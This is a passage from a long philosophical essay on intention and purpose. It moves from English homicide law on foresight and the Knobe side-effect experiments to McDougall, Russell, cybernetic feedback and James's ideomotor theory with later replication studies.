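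The judges were less clear about certainty. Lord Bridge, who introduced the example of the reluctant traveller to Manchester, said that the traveller intends to go there because it is morally certain that he will arrive. *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, a commentary on the later Woollin case, takes this to mean that foresight of a certain result is intention, while foresight of anything less is evidence of it. Duff finds both this view and its opposite in Lord Bridge's speech. He asks what the jury is supposed to infer if even foresight of certainty is only evidence. They cannot be inferring a desire, because the judges insisted that intention is distinct from desire. Holmes suspected more generally that when lawyers call something essential but always presume it from something else, the something else is usually the real requirement.

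In *R v Nedrick* (1986), another case in which a man started a fire to frighten a woman and killed a child, the Court of Appeal told judges that a jury may infer intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised this. The E-Law Resources case note *R v Woollin* describes a case that soon challenged this test. A man threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface and fractured his skull, and the trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.

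In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords replaced the defendant's murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, in a passage quoted in Legum's brief *R v. Woollin*, said that talk of a substantial risk blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. He also said that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. Judges still tell juries only that they are *entitled* to find intention in such cases, although Lord Steyn's statement sounds like a definition. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal decided that foresight of virtual certainty remains evidence of intention rather than its definition, but admitted that the difference is slight.

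Raising the threshold protects Lord Hailsham's surgeon, who thinks death only very probable, but not a surgeon who is certain of it. In 2000 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether doctors could separate conjoined twins when the operation would save one girl and inevitably kill the other. Two of the three judges thought that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend the weaker twin's death, and the third thought that they would not, but all three allowed the operation. The two who counted the death as intended had to justify the operation by the doctrine of necessity, so the wider meaning of "intention" did not decide what the surgeons were allowed to do.

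### Keeping foresight and purpose apart

English courts had required even less to convict people who helped in a crime. If two men set out on a burglary and one killed somebody, the other could be guilty of murder merely because he had foreseen that his companion might kill, whereas the killer himself had to intend to kill or to cause serious injury. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had shouted encouragement to a friend who then stabbed someone to death. The judges held that the law had erred some thirty years earlier by equating foresight with an intention to assist. A jury may treat foresight as evidence of that intention, sometimes as strong evidence, but must still decide whether the defendant had it.

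The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, handles this more neatly by separating purpose from knowledge instead of using "intention" to cover both. A person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is his conscious object, and *knowingly* if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. Terror Bomber kills purposely and Strategic Bomber kills knowingly. Either state of mind is enough for murder, so a prosecutor who proves that someone knew he would kill does not also have to prove that he wanted to.

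Where purpose matters more, the Code can explicitly require it. An accomplice, for example, must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. In the English law that Duff describes, by contrast, a gunsmith who knows that his customer will use a gun for a crime is guilty of aiding it, even if he cares only about profit.

The Code does not fully separate purpose from knowledge, because it counts a person as acting purposely towards a *circumstance* if he merely knows about it. English reformers proposed a similar distinction in 1985, defining "purposely" and "intentionally" separately, but Duff notes that no offence in their draft required purpose. The 1989 draft dropped the distinction. The American scheme remains more informative, because its verdicts record whether a jury found an aim or only knowledge.

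### The chairman and the environment

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested whether ordinary speakers draw a consistent line between foreseeing an effect and intending it. He questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits. Half read a version in which he also hears that it will harm the environment, and half read one in which he hears that it will help the environment. In both versions the chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. He approves the programme, and the predicted side effect follows.

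Of those who read the first version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said that he helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 77% of one group said that an officer intentionally sent soldiers into enemy fire, and 30% of the other group said that he intentionally sent them out of it. Across the two experiments, readers gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harmful versions and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones.

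The chairman foresees the side effect equally well in both versions and is equally indifferent to it. If people equated intention with foresight, they would have given the same answer to both. If they reserved "intentionally" for what an agent aims at, they would have said no to both.

The result has held up in Western samples. Many Labs 2 (2018), a project in which laboratories in dozens of countries repeated well-known psychology experiments, found the difference again among nearly 8,000 people. But it may not be universal. When Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) tested adults in eight cultures, the effect varied considerably, and it reversed in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, where people were more inclined to call the good side effect intentional. Their follow-up experiments suggested that the chairman's high status contributed to the reversal.

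Knobe proposes that moral judgement helps shape the concept of intentional action, so that people decide whether an act was intentional partly by deciding whether it was bad. Adams and Steadman replied that people say "intentionally" when they want to blame someone, and that denying it would have seemed to excuse the chairman. Guglielmo and Malle tested this by letting people choose among descriptions. A large majority thought it most accurate to say that the chairman *knowingly* harmed the environment, and few chose "intentionally". This favours Adams and Steadman's explanation, since many people seem to have picked "intentionally" only because the original question gave them no better way to hold him responsible.

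*Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* (Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues, 2015) reviews several other explanations. People may be responding to the breach of a norm, to the harm as a cost the chairman incurs for his profit, or to how well the harm fits his character. Blame and broken norms cannot fully explain the judgments, because researchers have found side effects that people call intentional even though they involve neither. The cost explanation may account for those cases better. But none of these explanations requires people to believe that the chairman was *trying* to harm the environment. Knobe later found that far fewer people would say that harming it was the chairman's intention than that he harmed it intentionally.

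### Asking people for their own examples

Skulmowski and colleagues suspected that the story of the chairman reveals little about everyday usage, because chairmen seldom announce that they care nothing for the environment. They therefore asked 131 English speakers online to invent six scenarios each, three in which a man called John did something intentionally and three in which a man called Paul did something unintentionally. The participants also explained why each action was intentional or unintentional. Pairs of students then sorted the 786 scenarios into categories.

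The pattern was the reverse of Knobe's. The coders judged that the outcome was good for John in 76% of the intentional scenarios and bad for Paul in 73% of the unintentional ones. For example, John changes the television channel, while Paul knocks a glass off the breakfast table. The 76% is approximate because the coders often disagreed about whether John's outcomes were good or neutral. Still, every coder found many more good outcomes than bad ones.

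To show that John had acted intentionally, participants mentioned his intention in 21% of explanations, a decision in 19%, prior thought in 18%, desire in 15%, doing one thing in order to achieve another in 14%, and his knowledge of the consequences in about 3%. The other answers probably imply some foresight, because nobody can plan an action without some idea of what it will lead to. Participants were also describing typical actions, in which people foresee what they want, so their examples cannot show how they would classify an unwanted side effect. Still, the study suggests that when people choose their own examples, they think of intentional action mainly in terms of what the agent has decided on or wants. Foresight becomes prominent when an experimenter or a prosecutor presents them with a harm.

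### Footprints in the snow

More than ten years before Knobe's experiment, Duff proposed that "intended" and "intentionally" have different uses. A man crosses a snow-covered lawn, knowing that he will leave footprints. He does not intend to mark the snow, and it would normally be odd even to say that he marks it intentionally. Saying so would not be odd if somebody had asked for the snow to be left untouched. His aim and foresight could be the same in both cases, but the request is a reason not to mark the snow, and others can ask him why he did it anyway.

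Duff concludes that people intentionally bring about whatever they aim at, along with any foreseen side effects that count as reasons against what they do. This would explain why the chairman gets blame but no credit. Duff had noticed the same asymmetry with the factory owner who foresees that he will benefit the unemployed. The owner deserves praise for this only if he was aiming at it, but he would have to answer for a foreseen harm whether or not he aimed at it.

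People who agree about all the psychological facts can still disagree about what someone did intentionally. An examiner might fail a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career. A critic may say that he ruined her career intentionally. The examiner may reply that his job was to judge the thesis and that her career was not his to consider. They agree about what he wanted and foresaw, but disagree about whether he should have considered her career. Duff suggests that a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl of fifteen may similarly be able to deny that the doctor intentionally assists unlawful sex, because the doctor's duty is to the patient's health. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells them for the same use may not be able to deny it.

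What an agent intends depends on the agent's own reasons, not on an observer's view of right and wrong. So when judges or members of the public count foresight as intention, they are mostly deciding what a person must answer for. Foresight is often the right basis for that decision, but their judgments are poor evidence that foresight is what makes behaviour purposive. The difference is clearest when no harm occurs. If Strategic Bomber's bombs fail to explode, he has tried and failed to destroy a munitions plant, but he has not tried and failed to kill the children, even though he knew the explosion would kill them.

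## Striving as the core of purposive behaviour

If foreseeing a result is not enough to make it an aim, perhaps purpose does not depend on foresight at all. Terror Bomber, unlike Strategic Bomber, would follow the children if they moved. A dog that has lost a rabbit's scent also searches until it finds it again, presumably without much of a plan. Several writers have concluded that purpose is fundamentally striving. They disagree about how much foresight striving requires, and those who think it requires none have trouble explaining what the agent is striving for.

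### McDougall's argument

McDougall set out his theory in a chapter he added to his book three and a half years after its first edition of 1908. He began with four marks of behaviour that an onlooker can see in any living thing. A behaving creature persists towards an end despite obstacles and stops on reaching it. It varies its movements until something works. Its whole body takes part, whereas in a reflex only a limb moves. When the same situation recurs, it usually reaches the end more efficiently, whereas a machine repeats the same movements, apart from the effects of wear.

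The first two marks together make up striving. The other two, improvement with practice and involvement of the whole body, are less reliable, since a typist who stopped improving years ago and uses little more than her hands still types on purpose.

McDougall expected the objection that "purpose" implies awareness of a goal, which the simplest animals presumably lack. His answer amounts to an argument in four steps:

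1. People picture many actions without doing them or feeling any inclination to do them.
2. When people do act for an end, their anticipation of it is always incomplete. It ranges from a detailed plan down to a vague expectation that something will change.
3. No point in that range marks the start of a different kind of process, so a clear idea of the end is not essential to purpose.
4. What starts an action is a disposition to strive for a certain kind of end. Perceiving some object awakens the disposition, which then sustains the activity until the creature reaches the end. Anticipation only guides the details.

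In support of the first step, McDougall remarks that picturing an action more clearly often makes people more averse to it. In a later essay, he uses a similar point against the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who held that every capacity to do something is also an impulse to do it. A man may know dozens of nursery rhymes for decades and recite none until he has children, so something other than the capacity must determine when he uses it. Here McDougall disagrees with William James.

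McDougall gives some ordinary examples for the second step. Someone with a tickle in her throat coughs or reaches for a glass of water with only a sketchy thought of what this will achieve. Someone writhing with an internal pain has hardly any idea what would help.

The first step shows that picturing an action is not enough to produce it, but not that people can act without picturing anything. Dispositions are not enough either, since on McDougall's account they stay inactive until a perception activates them. To rank the two, he needs cases in which one changes while the other stays the same.

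His later essay supplies half of such a comparison. If a meek man and an ambitious man both hear the delights of fame described, only the ambitious man will pursue it. For the other half, suppose a hungry man has no idea where to find food. He will still search, though clumsily. Desire seems to determine whether someone makes an effort, and foresight how well directed that effort is. Experiments in which rats approach a cue for salt as soon as their bodies need salt test the same idea more rigorously.

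But the comparison fails if there is no foresight at all. McDougall describes this limit as a bare feeling that refers to no object and produces completely undirected movement. Such movement is not *towards* anything, so by his own first mark it is not behaviour. He doubted that even the simplest animals are in this condition. In the later essay, written about 1930, he said more firmly that awareness of the goal, "however vague", guides all striving, and that knowing, striving and satisfaction are aspects of one process that never occur separately. When his ally Percy Nunn described some purposive processes as unconscious, McDougall replied that even these must involve some dim, short-range foresight.

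This weakens his claim considerably. If some anticipation accompanies every case of striving, the gradual fading in his second step supports the view that purpose always involves a little foresight at least as well as the view that purpose does not depend on foresight. He can still claim that foresight alone moves nobody, which is close to Aristotle's position in *De Anima*.

### "Because it is his nature"

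McDougall's theory also has to explain why a creature strives for one thing rather than another. He answers, "Because it is his nature to do so." This resembles the explanation given by the doctor in Molière's comedy, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If the only evidence that a dog has a disposition to seek food is that it seeks food, citing the disposition does not help explain the behaviour.

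McDougall defends treating dispositions as ultimate facts in psychology by arguing that every science leaves some facts unexplained. Physicists accept as an ultimate fact that a moving body keeps moving in a straight line, and they explain particular motions by such laws without explaining the laws. He adds that hedonists, who say that people act only to gain pleasure or avoid pain, seem to explain more only because nobody thinks to ask them why people prefer pleasure.

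The comparison with physics is only partly right. The law of inertia covers all bodies with one principle, and physicists can calculate from it. McDougall needs a separate disposition for each type of goal, and little stops him from adding another whenever an action doesn't fit, so no action could prove him wrong. For example, he says that painful sensations spur people to act by exciting the instinct of fear. If there turn out to be cases without fear, he is ready to postulate another instinct, for withdrawing from pain, much like the instinct to scratch an itch.

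Still, "it is his nature" explains something, in the modest way that "it was brittle" explains why a glass broke when a tin cup did not. McDougall claims that all members of a species seek the same few types of goal, even if they have never reached the goal before or seen another animal seek it. This claim could have been false. It also conflicts with hedonism, because if a man enjoys his dinner only when he already has an appetite, his appetite cannot be a desire for the enjoyment. And an observer who infers from one episode that a dog is hungry can predict that it will dig if running fails and ignore meat once it is full.

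McDougall did not explain what makes food the goal of a dog's disposition, and he declined to analyse dispositions further. His account of how species acquired them relied on animals inheriting their parents' acquired habits, an idea that biologists have since rejected as a general explanation of instinct.

### Russell's behaviour-cycles

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the philosopher Bertrand Russell tried to say what makes something the object of a desire without mentioning natures or anticipation. He thought the common-sense view of desire was radically mistaken. On that view, "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" express different attitudes to the same image of rain, and a person first imagines something and then pursues it. Russell replaced this view with three definitions.

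A *behaviour-cycle* is a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of rest. An animal *desires* that result while the cycle lasts. A hungry dog is restless, sniffs about, goes where it has often found food, eats, and lies down. For Russell, the dog desires food because food ends this pattern, whether or not the dog thinks of food.

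Russell based his view that purposive behaviour does not require foresight partly on nesting birds. A pair mates, builds a nest, lays eggs, broods and feeds its young until they are grown. He found it impossible to believe that birds doing this for the first time foresee the result, so he concluded that each act must have its own impulse. In people, he thought, discomfort supplies the impulse, so that desire is at first "a push, not a pull". For example, someone reading at the table may eat without noticing and stop when she is full, just as she would if she were paying attention.

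His other reason came from psychoanalysis, which had persuaded him that people's actions often serve a different end from the one they profess. People say they punish criminals to reform them, but Russell observes that the penalties have always been harsher than this aim would explain, and suspects an impulse to hurt people they hate. He therefore defines *conscious* desire as desire together with a true belief about what will end the discomfort. Russell points out that such beliefs can easily be mistaken, so people have to discover what they want by watching what they do, as they would with anyone else.

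Russell knew that his definitions might include too much. A river is restless until it reaches the sea, and an animal that falls off a cliff struggles until it hits the ground and then lies still. He excluded the river because physics explains its movement. He excluded the fall because it is mechanical and because animals that survive one tend not to repeat it. He conceded that physics and chemistry might also explain animals' behaviour if we knew more about them, and that we might then stop attributing desires to animals.

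Russell's account goes well beyond McDougall's, which always included a dim awareness of the goal. It also reverses the ordinary explanation of the dog's behaviour. Most people would say that the dog stopped because it had got the food it wanted, whereas Russell has to say that it wanted the food because the food made it stop.

Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked this reversal. If he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, then on Russell's theory he had wanted the punch. He also noted that, on this theory, it makes no sense to say "I wished for an apple, but a pear ..."

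Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell had used a similar argument in 1913 against James's theory of knowledge. A man sets out to find his dog and on the way falls into a coal-cellar, into which the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but he can hardly claim to have known where it was. Griffin then changes the example so that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so Russell would have to say that the man had wanted to fall into a cellar.

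### Attempts to repair Russell's theory

Russell's definition makes an exception for accidents, and a punch looks like an accident. But he defines an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws, and as Griffin replies, those laws operate in every step anyone takes. If a bottle slips from a thirsty man's hand, it may fall exactly as it would if he had dropped it deliberately. We call the slip an accident because we already know that he wanted a drink. The exception for new cycles has the same fault. Suppose someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple. To say that apple-seeking has replaced banana-seeking, we have to know already what she came for, which Russell's definition was supposed to help us find out.

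Alternatively, the purpose of a cycle could be the result in which cycles *of that kind* tend to end. Searches for apples, for example, seldom end in punches. But Griffin objects that we cannot count how such searches end until we have decided which episodes are searches for apples, and under this theory we can decide that only by how they end. Even if we could count them, the theory would misdescribe anyone who usually fails. It would imply that a police force that rarely catches criminals wants them to escape, and that a man who always sets out to do 75 push-ups but gives up at 50 wanted to do 50.

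Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, makes a more promising repair by separating three things that may happen to a desire. It may merely *cease*, as it does after the punch. It may be *satisfied*, meaning that the person feels pleasure or relief. Or it may be *fulfilled*, meaning that what the person wanted comes about. If the object of a desire must satisfy it, and the satisfaction must result from behaviour that the discomfort caused, then the punch doesn't qualify, because it brings no pleasure. Nor does a mood-lifting drug that a stranger secretly puts in someone's coffee, because the drinker did nothing to bring about the pleasure.

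But the repaired theory still fails on Wittgenstein's pear example. In Baumann's version, Annie wants a ham sandwich, gets a cheese one, and likes it better than she would have liked the ham. Her desire is satisfied but not fulfilled, yet the repaired theory implies that she wanted cheese all along. Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein that the object of Annie's desire was ham before she ate anything, whatever turned out to please her.

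Baumann keeps a smaller role for Russell's idea. It would be very odd for a rational person to say "I want an apple, but it won't satisfy me in any way," and people do learn from past satisfactions what to want. However, this connects desire with satisfaction through a belief about whether the apple will satisfy, which is foresight.

In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) describes Ruth Millikan's view that an action's function depends on what earlier actions of its type achieved, provided that those successes explain why the agent acts this way now. On her view, a man's action of buying a friend lilies has the function of cheering her up if such gifts have cheered people up before and that is why he buys them.

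On this view, Russell's dog is searching for food because dogs that searched this way found food and survived. Punches played no part in that history. The view also explains behaviour that usually fails, since a predator that catches nothing nine times out of ten still hunts because some past hunts succeeded. It has more trouble explaining new aims. Griffin mentions people who looked for the elixir of life, a drink that would make them live for ever. Nobody had ever found one, so past success can't explain why they looked for it.

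### Purpose as negative feedback

All these repairs locate the goal at the end of the activity, either now or in the past. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked instead at the corrections made along the way. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their essay to wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

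Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object "reaches a definite correlation" in space or time with something else. A clock is orderly but not purposeful, because its hands are not heading for any final position. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, and it works by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between a thing and its goal controls what it does next so as to reduce the gap.

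Suppose that a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's propellers. Let *e* be the angle between its heading and the sound. At each step it turns towards the sound by *k* times that angle, so if the ship's movement is small enough to ignore, the remaining error is

e(new) = e − k × e = (1 − k) × e

If *k* is 0.5, an error of 40 degrees shrinks to 20, then 10, then 5. If a current knocks the torpedo off course and the error jumps to 30, the next step reduces it to 15. If *k* is 2.5, each turn goes too far, and an error of 40 becomes −60, then 90, then −135. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that misses its target this way. They compare it with patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

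The torpedo responds only to its present error, so nobody has to suppose that a future collision causes it to turn. It also does not have to predict anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat prediction as a refinement found in only some purposeful behaviour. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. On this account, striving comes first and foresight makes it more effective.

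Feedback also deals with the punch better than Russell's exceptions did. A shell that sinks the torpedo ends its run, but the torpedo was not correcting its course to get closer to the shell. A hungry man who reaches round a jug for an apple is likewise closing the distance between his hand and the apple, not between his stomach and someone's fist. The goal is what the corrections bring closer, and an observer can often identify it before the activity ends. This does not work for every action. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for any correction, as Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledge, so an observer would have to compare many strikes to identify its goal.

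Later theorists in this tradition tended to define goals by persistence and variety of means, much like McDougall's first two marks. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects that a marble in a bowl passes both tests, since it returns to the bottom by whatever route is open when pushed in any direction. The philosopher Ernest Nagel replied that independent variables must govern a system with a goal. Bedau answers with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, and then with a steel pendulum above a magnet, which returns to rest under two independent forces. Neither has a goal, and Bedau concludes that a purely descriptive test will not work and that any successful test must also take account of what is good or valuable.

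Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble and the pendulums, because they count behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy. The marble rolls back using energy from whoever pushed it. But they cannot exclude a thermostat connected to a heater. Bennett's objection to devices with a single mechanism would exclude the thermostat, but also the torpedo. Feedback therefore seems to be a feature of most striving, but not sufficient for having desires.

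### Goals that do not exist

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found the 1943 definitions too loose. Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, so a rock "behaves" when animals walk past it. They never explain "correlation", which ordinarily means only a mutual relation between two things, so almost any result would count as one. Taylor also suspected that nobody could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. As the torpedo closes in, it gets nearer to the ship, the propellers, the noise and the captain's bunk, and we seem to call the ship its target only because we know what torpedoes are for.

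Experiments can partly show what a torpedo's course corrections are directed at. If a ship's captain moves his bunk to the other end of the ship, an approaching torpedo does not change course. If somebody tows a noisy decoy past the ship, the torpedo follows the decoy. So its corrections are directed at the noise, and only the engineers intended the ship as the target.

Taylor's most serious objection is that people can pursue goals that do not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal by a relation to "another object or event" and hold that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal. An alchemist may spend his life looking for the elixir of life. Since there is no elixir, he cannot be correlated with it or receive signals from it, but he is certainly looking for something.

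Talk of signals from the goal is misleading even in simpler cases. Suppose that a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The signal comes from the air in the room, and the thermostat turns the heater on because that air is 3 degrees below the setting. Now suppose that a window is broken and the heater, running constantly, can never raise the room above 17. The room never reaches 20 degrees, but the thermostat still works towards that temperature, because its setting determines when the heater would switch off.

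Defenders of feedback can say that a goal is the condition that *would* end the corrections, whether or not it ever occurs. A torpedo in an empty sea is still seeking noise because it would turn towards a noise if there were one. This definition allows the theory to cover cases where the goal merely happens to be absent, but it requires something in the device or its design that fixes the condition in advance.

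Impossible goals are harder to explain. Suppose Rhea and Sol are both testing larger and larger numbers to see whether they are prime. Rhea wants to find the largest prime, and Sol wants to find as many large primes as he can. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, so no discovery could complete Rhea's search. Their work may look the same for years. If someone then shows them Euclid's proof, Sol will carry on, but Rhea will give up. She can still find the same numbers as before, but she now sees that none of them fits her idea. An observer can tell their aims apart by what they do, but this difference in behaviour depends on what each of them has in mind.

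### What striving can specify by itself

Striving can have an end that the agent does not represent, but that end can be only as specific as the differences to which the agent responds. Many birds, for example, will keep sitting on a wooden egg. Their persistence is directed at having something egg-like under them, not at preserving the species, even if that is why such behaviour evolved. Striving of this kind cannot be directed at an elixir or a largest prime. Nor can it be directed at a thing under one description rather than another. In another of Baumann's examples, someone wants a piece of the cake on the left, which is also the last cake the chef made the night before. His reaching for it does not show that he wants it as the cake on the left unless he also has some way of thinking about it.

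Russell was wrong to remove the idea of the end entirely, at least for people. But foresight requires more than an idea of an end, because it also connects the end with one's own action. A thermostat's setting, if it represents anything, represents a temperature, but nothing in the device represents the heater as a way of reaching that temperature.

People can be in a similar position. Butterfill describes someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave and starts to run. She may not know whether she is running to reach the bus in time or to make the driver notice her and wait. She knows what she wants to happen but has only a very rough idea of how running will help. The man writhing in pain wants the pain to stop but has no idea what would stop it.

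Striving for a definite end therefore seems to require something that determines what would count as success, but not an expectation of succeeding or a view about how to succeed. Davidson's man with the carbon paper presses so hard on the pen because he knows what it would be to make ten copies.

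## Anticipation as the core of purposive behaviour

An anticipation might move a person to act without a separate desire. Davidson describes a man who presses on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. The man's idea of the ten copies fixes what would count as success, but McDougall and Russell thought that something else, such as an instinct or a discomfort, has to make a person like him press. William James, however, held that the idea of a movement produces the movement unless another idea prevents it. Velleman's view of intention as a self-fulfilling expectation is similar, because in both theories an anticipation brings about what it anticipates. But James was explaining how a thought can move a limb, while Velleman was explaining what it is to have decided on something.

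### Getting out of a warm bed

In *Psychology / Briefer Course* (1892), James illustrates his theory with the example of getting up on a freezing morning. A man lies in bed telling himself that he will be late, but the warmth keeps him there. Then his mind wanders to something he has to do that day. While he is briefly thinking of neither the warmth nor the cold, the idea of getting up occurs to him, and he finds that he is up without having forced himself to move.

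In James's account of *ideomotor* action, every representation of a movement tends to produce that movement, and does so fully unless a conflicting representation is present at the same time. He thought people represent a movement by its effects, such as how a raised arm looks and feels. In his view, a thought is part of a nervous process already on its way to the muscles, so it doesn't need an act of will to add force to it. People need an explicit decision only to overcome a conflicting idea.

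McDougall's argument begins with the obvious objection that people picture many actions without performing them. A woman waiting for a train can picture herself stepping off the platform and stay where she is. James replies that other ideas prevent the action "in every such case, without exception". In his demonstration, someone holds a finger straight while trying to feel as if she were bending it. The finger tingles but doesn't bend, because she is also thinking of keeping it straight. It bends once she thinks only of bending it.

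The demonstration works because the instructions supply the blocking idea, so we know it is there. The woman on the platform may well have one too, since she can hardly picture the step without thinking of the train. In many other cases, though, the only evidence of a blocking idea is that the person did not act. If James may assume one whenever someone fails to act, no such failure could count against his theory.

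He does make one prediction that avoids this problem, which is that even a blocked idea should cause a slight movement. He quotes the philosopher Hermann Lotze on spectators whose arms twitch as they watch a billiard ball or a swordsman's thrust, and he mentions stage mind readers who were really feeling tiny movements in a helper's muscles. These cases suggest that thoughts do cause small movements. But someone watching a billiard ball usually wants it to go a certain way, so his arm may move because of his wish and not just his idea.

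*Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* (2023) avoids that confusion by using ideas that nobody has any stake in. It describes how an abstract judgement, such as classing a stimulus as long, can affect a person's movement without her willing it, for example by prolonging her press on a key. This supports James's general claim that ideas have motor effects. It gives less support to the claim that anticipation is the core of purpose, because "long" is not a result that the person foresees, and the idea alters a movement she was already going to make.

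James later adds that an idea moves people only if it is intense enough. Ideas usually have this intensity when they represent objects of appetite, passion or emotion, pleasures or pains, things people habitually respond to, or things close at hand. Remote or abstract considerations usually lack it and prevail only with effort.

This gives James a second and more believable explanation of inaction. A man who remembers a nursery rhyme without reciting it need not be holding anything back, because the idea may be too weak. But suppose a hungry man and a well-fed man both think of bread, and only the hungry man goes to the kitchen. James could say that appetite makes the thought more intense and that this intensity causes the movement. Even so, appetite would determine which thoughts lead to action, which is most of what those who put desire first want to claim. An older German statement of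 the theory, which Janczyk (2020) quotes in translation, is more cautious than James's. On that version, a voluntary movement requires an intense image of its effect, but the image alone is not enough to carry the movement out.

### Expecting a flood

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry also defined purposive behaviour by expectation. His term is *interest*, which covers liking, wanting, hoping, fearing and every other way of being for or against something. In *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, he defines an interest as "a train of events determined by expectation of its outcome". Peace is an object of someone's interest if she does things because she believes they will lead to it or prevent it.

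This definition avoids the main fault in Russell's. In *The Object of Interest*, Perry rejects the idea that an animal wants whatever ends its restlessness. Once the animal is at rest, it is no longer pursuing anything, just as a house is no longer a builder's project once he has built it. Perry also denies that hunger is a desire for its own satisfaction. If every interest were an interest in its own fulfilment, each would require a further interest in that fulfilment, and so on without end. He concludes that the object of an interest must be something the agent has in view from the start, whether or not it ever comes about. This account fits the alchemist, who can be guided by the elixir he has in mind even though no elixir exists.

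Perry must be using "expectation" in a weak sense here. People who work for peace during a war may think peace unlikely, and he counts hoping as an interest. He can only mean that they represent peace as a prospect that events may or may not fulfil.

Unlike James's rule that the idea of a thing tends to produce it, Perry's definition accounts for people who act to prevent what they expect. A woman who expects a flood, for example, piles up sandbags to keep water out of her kitchen. Perry observes that the same rumour may lead some people to hasten an event, others to prevent it, and others to wait out of curiosity. They all expect the same thing, and the rumour is equally true or false for each of them. Perry therefore says that an interest includes an expectation but is also *for* or *against* what the person expects. In *Motor-Affective Psychology*, he traces the energy of an interest to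 drives, which he describes as both a readiness and an impulse to act.

A defender of James could answer that the idea of a dry kitchen moves the woman. That may be so, but she also has the idea of a wet kitchen, and probably a more vivid one. James needs to explain why she acts on the idea of the dry kitchen, and the natural explanation is that she wants her kitchen dry.

### Key presses and tones

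Ideomotor theory had little influence in the early twentieth century, when most experimental psychologists explained behaviour by its stimuli. Some of the psychologists who later revived it adopted a stronger version than James's. Kunde, Koch and Hoffmann (2004) describe this version as the claim that people can select or start an intentional action only by anticipating what they will sense as a result. They say that evidence for it was scarce at the time.

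The best-known evidence comes from Elsner and Hommel's *Effect anticipation and action control* (2001), which proposes that people learn to control their actions in two stages. First they make movements and unintentionally learn what follows each one. The resulting association works in both directions, so they can later produce a movement by thinking of its result.

Each of the four experiments began with a learning phase, in which participants chose freely between a left and a right key. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low tone, but the experimenters told participants that the tones were irrelevant. In the test phase, the tones came first. In the first experiment, participants who had to answer each tone with the key that had produced it were faster than those who had to answer with the other key. In the remaining experiments, participants could press either key after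 the tone, and they tended to choose the one that had produced it.

James would predict both results. Hearing a tone gives someone the idea of it, and that idea makes her readier to do what used to cause it. But the effect on speed was smaller when key presses in the test phase no longer produced tones. *The impact of the verbal instruction and task characteristics* gives two possible reasons. When the presses still produced tones, participants in the second group heard one tone before the press and a different one after it, and the mismatch may have confused and slowed them. Alternatively, the association may fade once a key stops working, just as people stop reaching for a light switch that no longer does anything.

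In *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022) repeated one of the free-choice experiments and five other classic studies in this tradition. The original samples ranged from 8 to 18 people, so the team recruited 120, with 30 in each of four German laboratories. They replicated the main results, but the effects were considerably smaller than in the originals.

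The free-choice result is therefore probably real, but it may not show what Elsner and Hommel thought it did. Sun, Custers and colleagues (2020), in *Ideomotor Action*, ran a version with 300 learning trials and 288 test trials. People who had heard nothing about the tones beforehand chose the matching key 61% of the time, and people who had been told which key caused which tone chose it 70% of the time. These averages are misleading because most participants chose at random, while some chose the matching key nearly every time. If three-quarters of a group choose at random and the rest choose the matching key 95% of the time, the group's average is about 61%, even though no individual tends to choose it at that rate.

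This pattern suggests that a few people noticed the pairing and decided to use it as a rule. *Is there hierarchical generalization in response-effect learning?*, by Eichfelder, Franz and Janczyk (2023), reports a similar split. It also describes a mouse-tracking experiment in which the earlier pairing influenced participants who waited for the stimulus before deciding, but not those who decided before it appeared. If the tones affect people only when they let them, the idea of the result does not set off the movement in James's sense.

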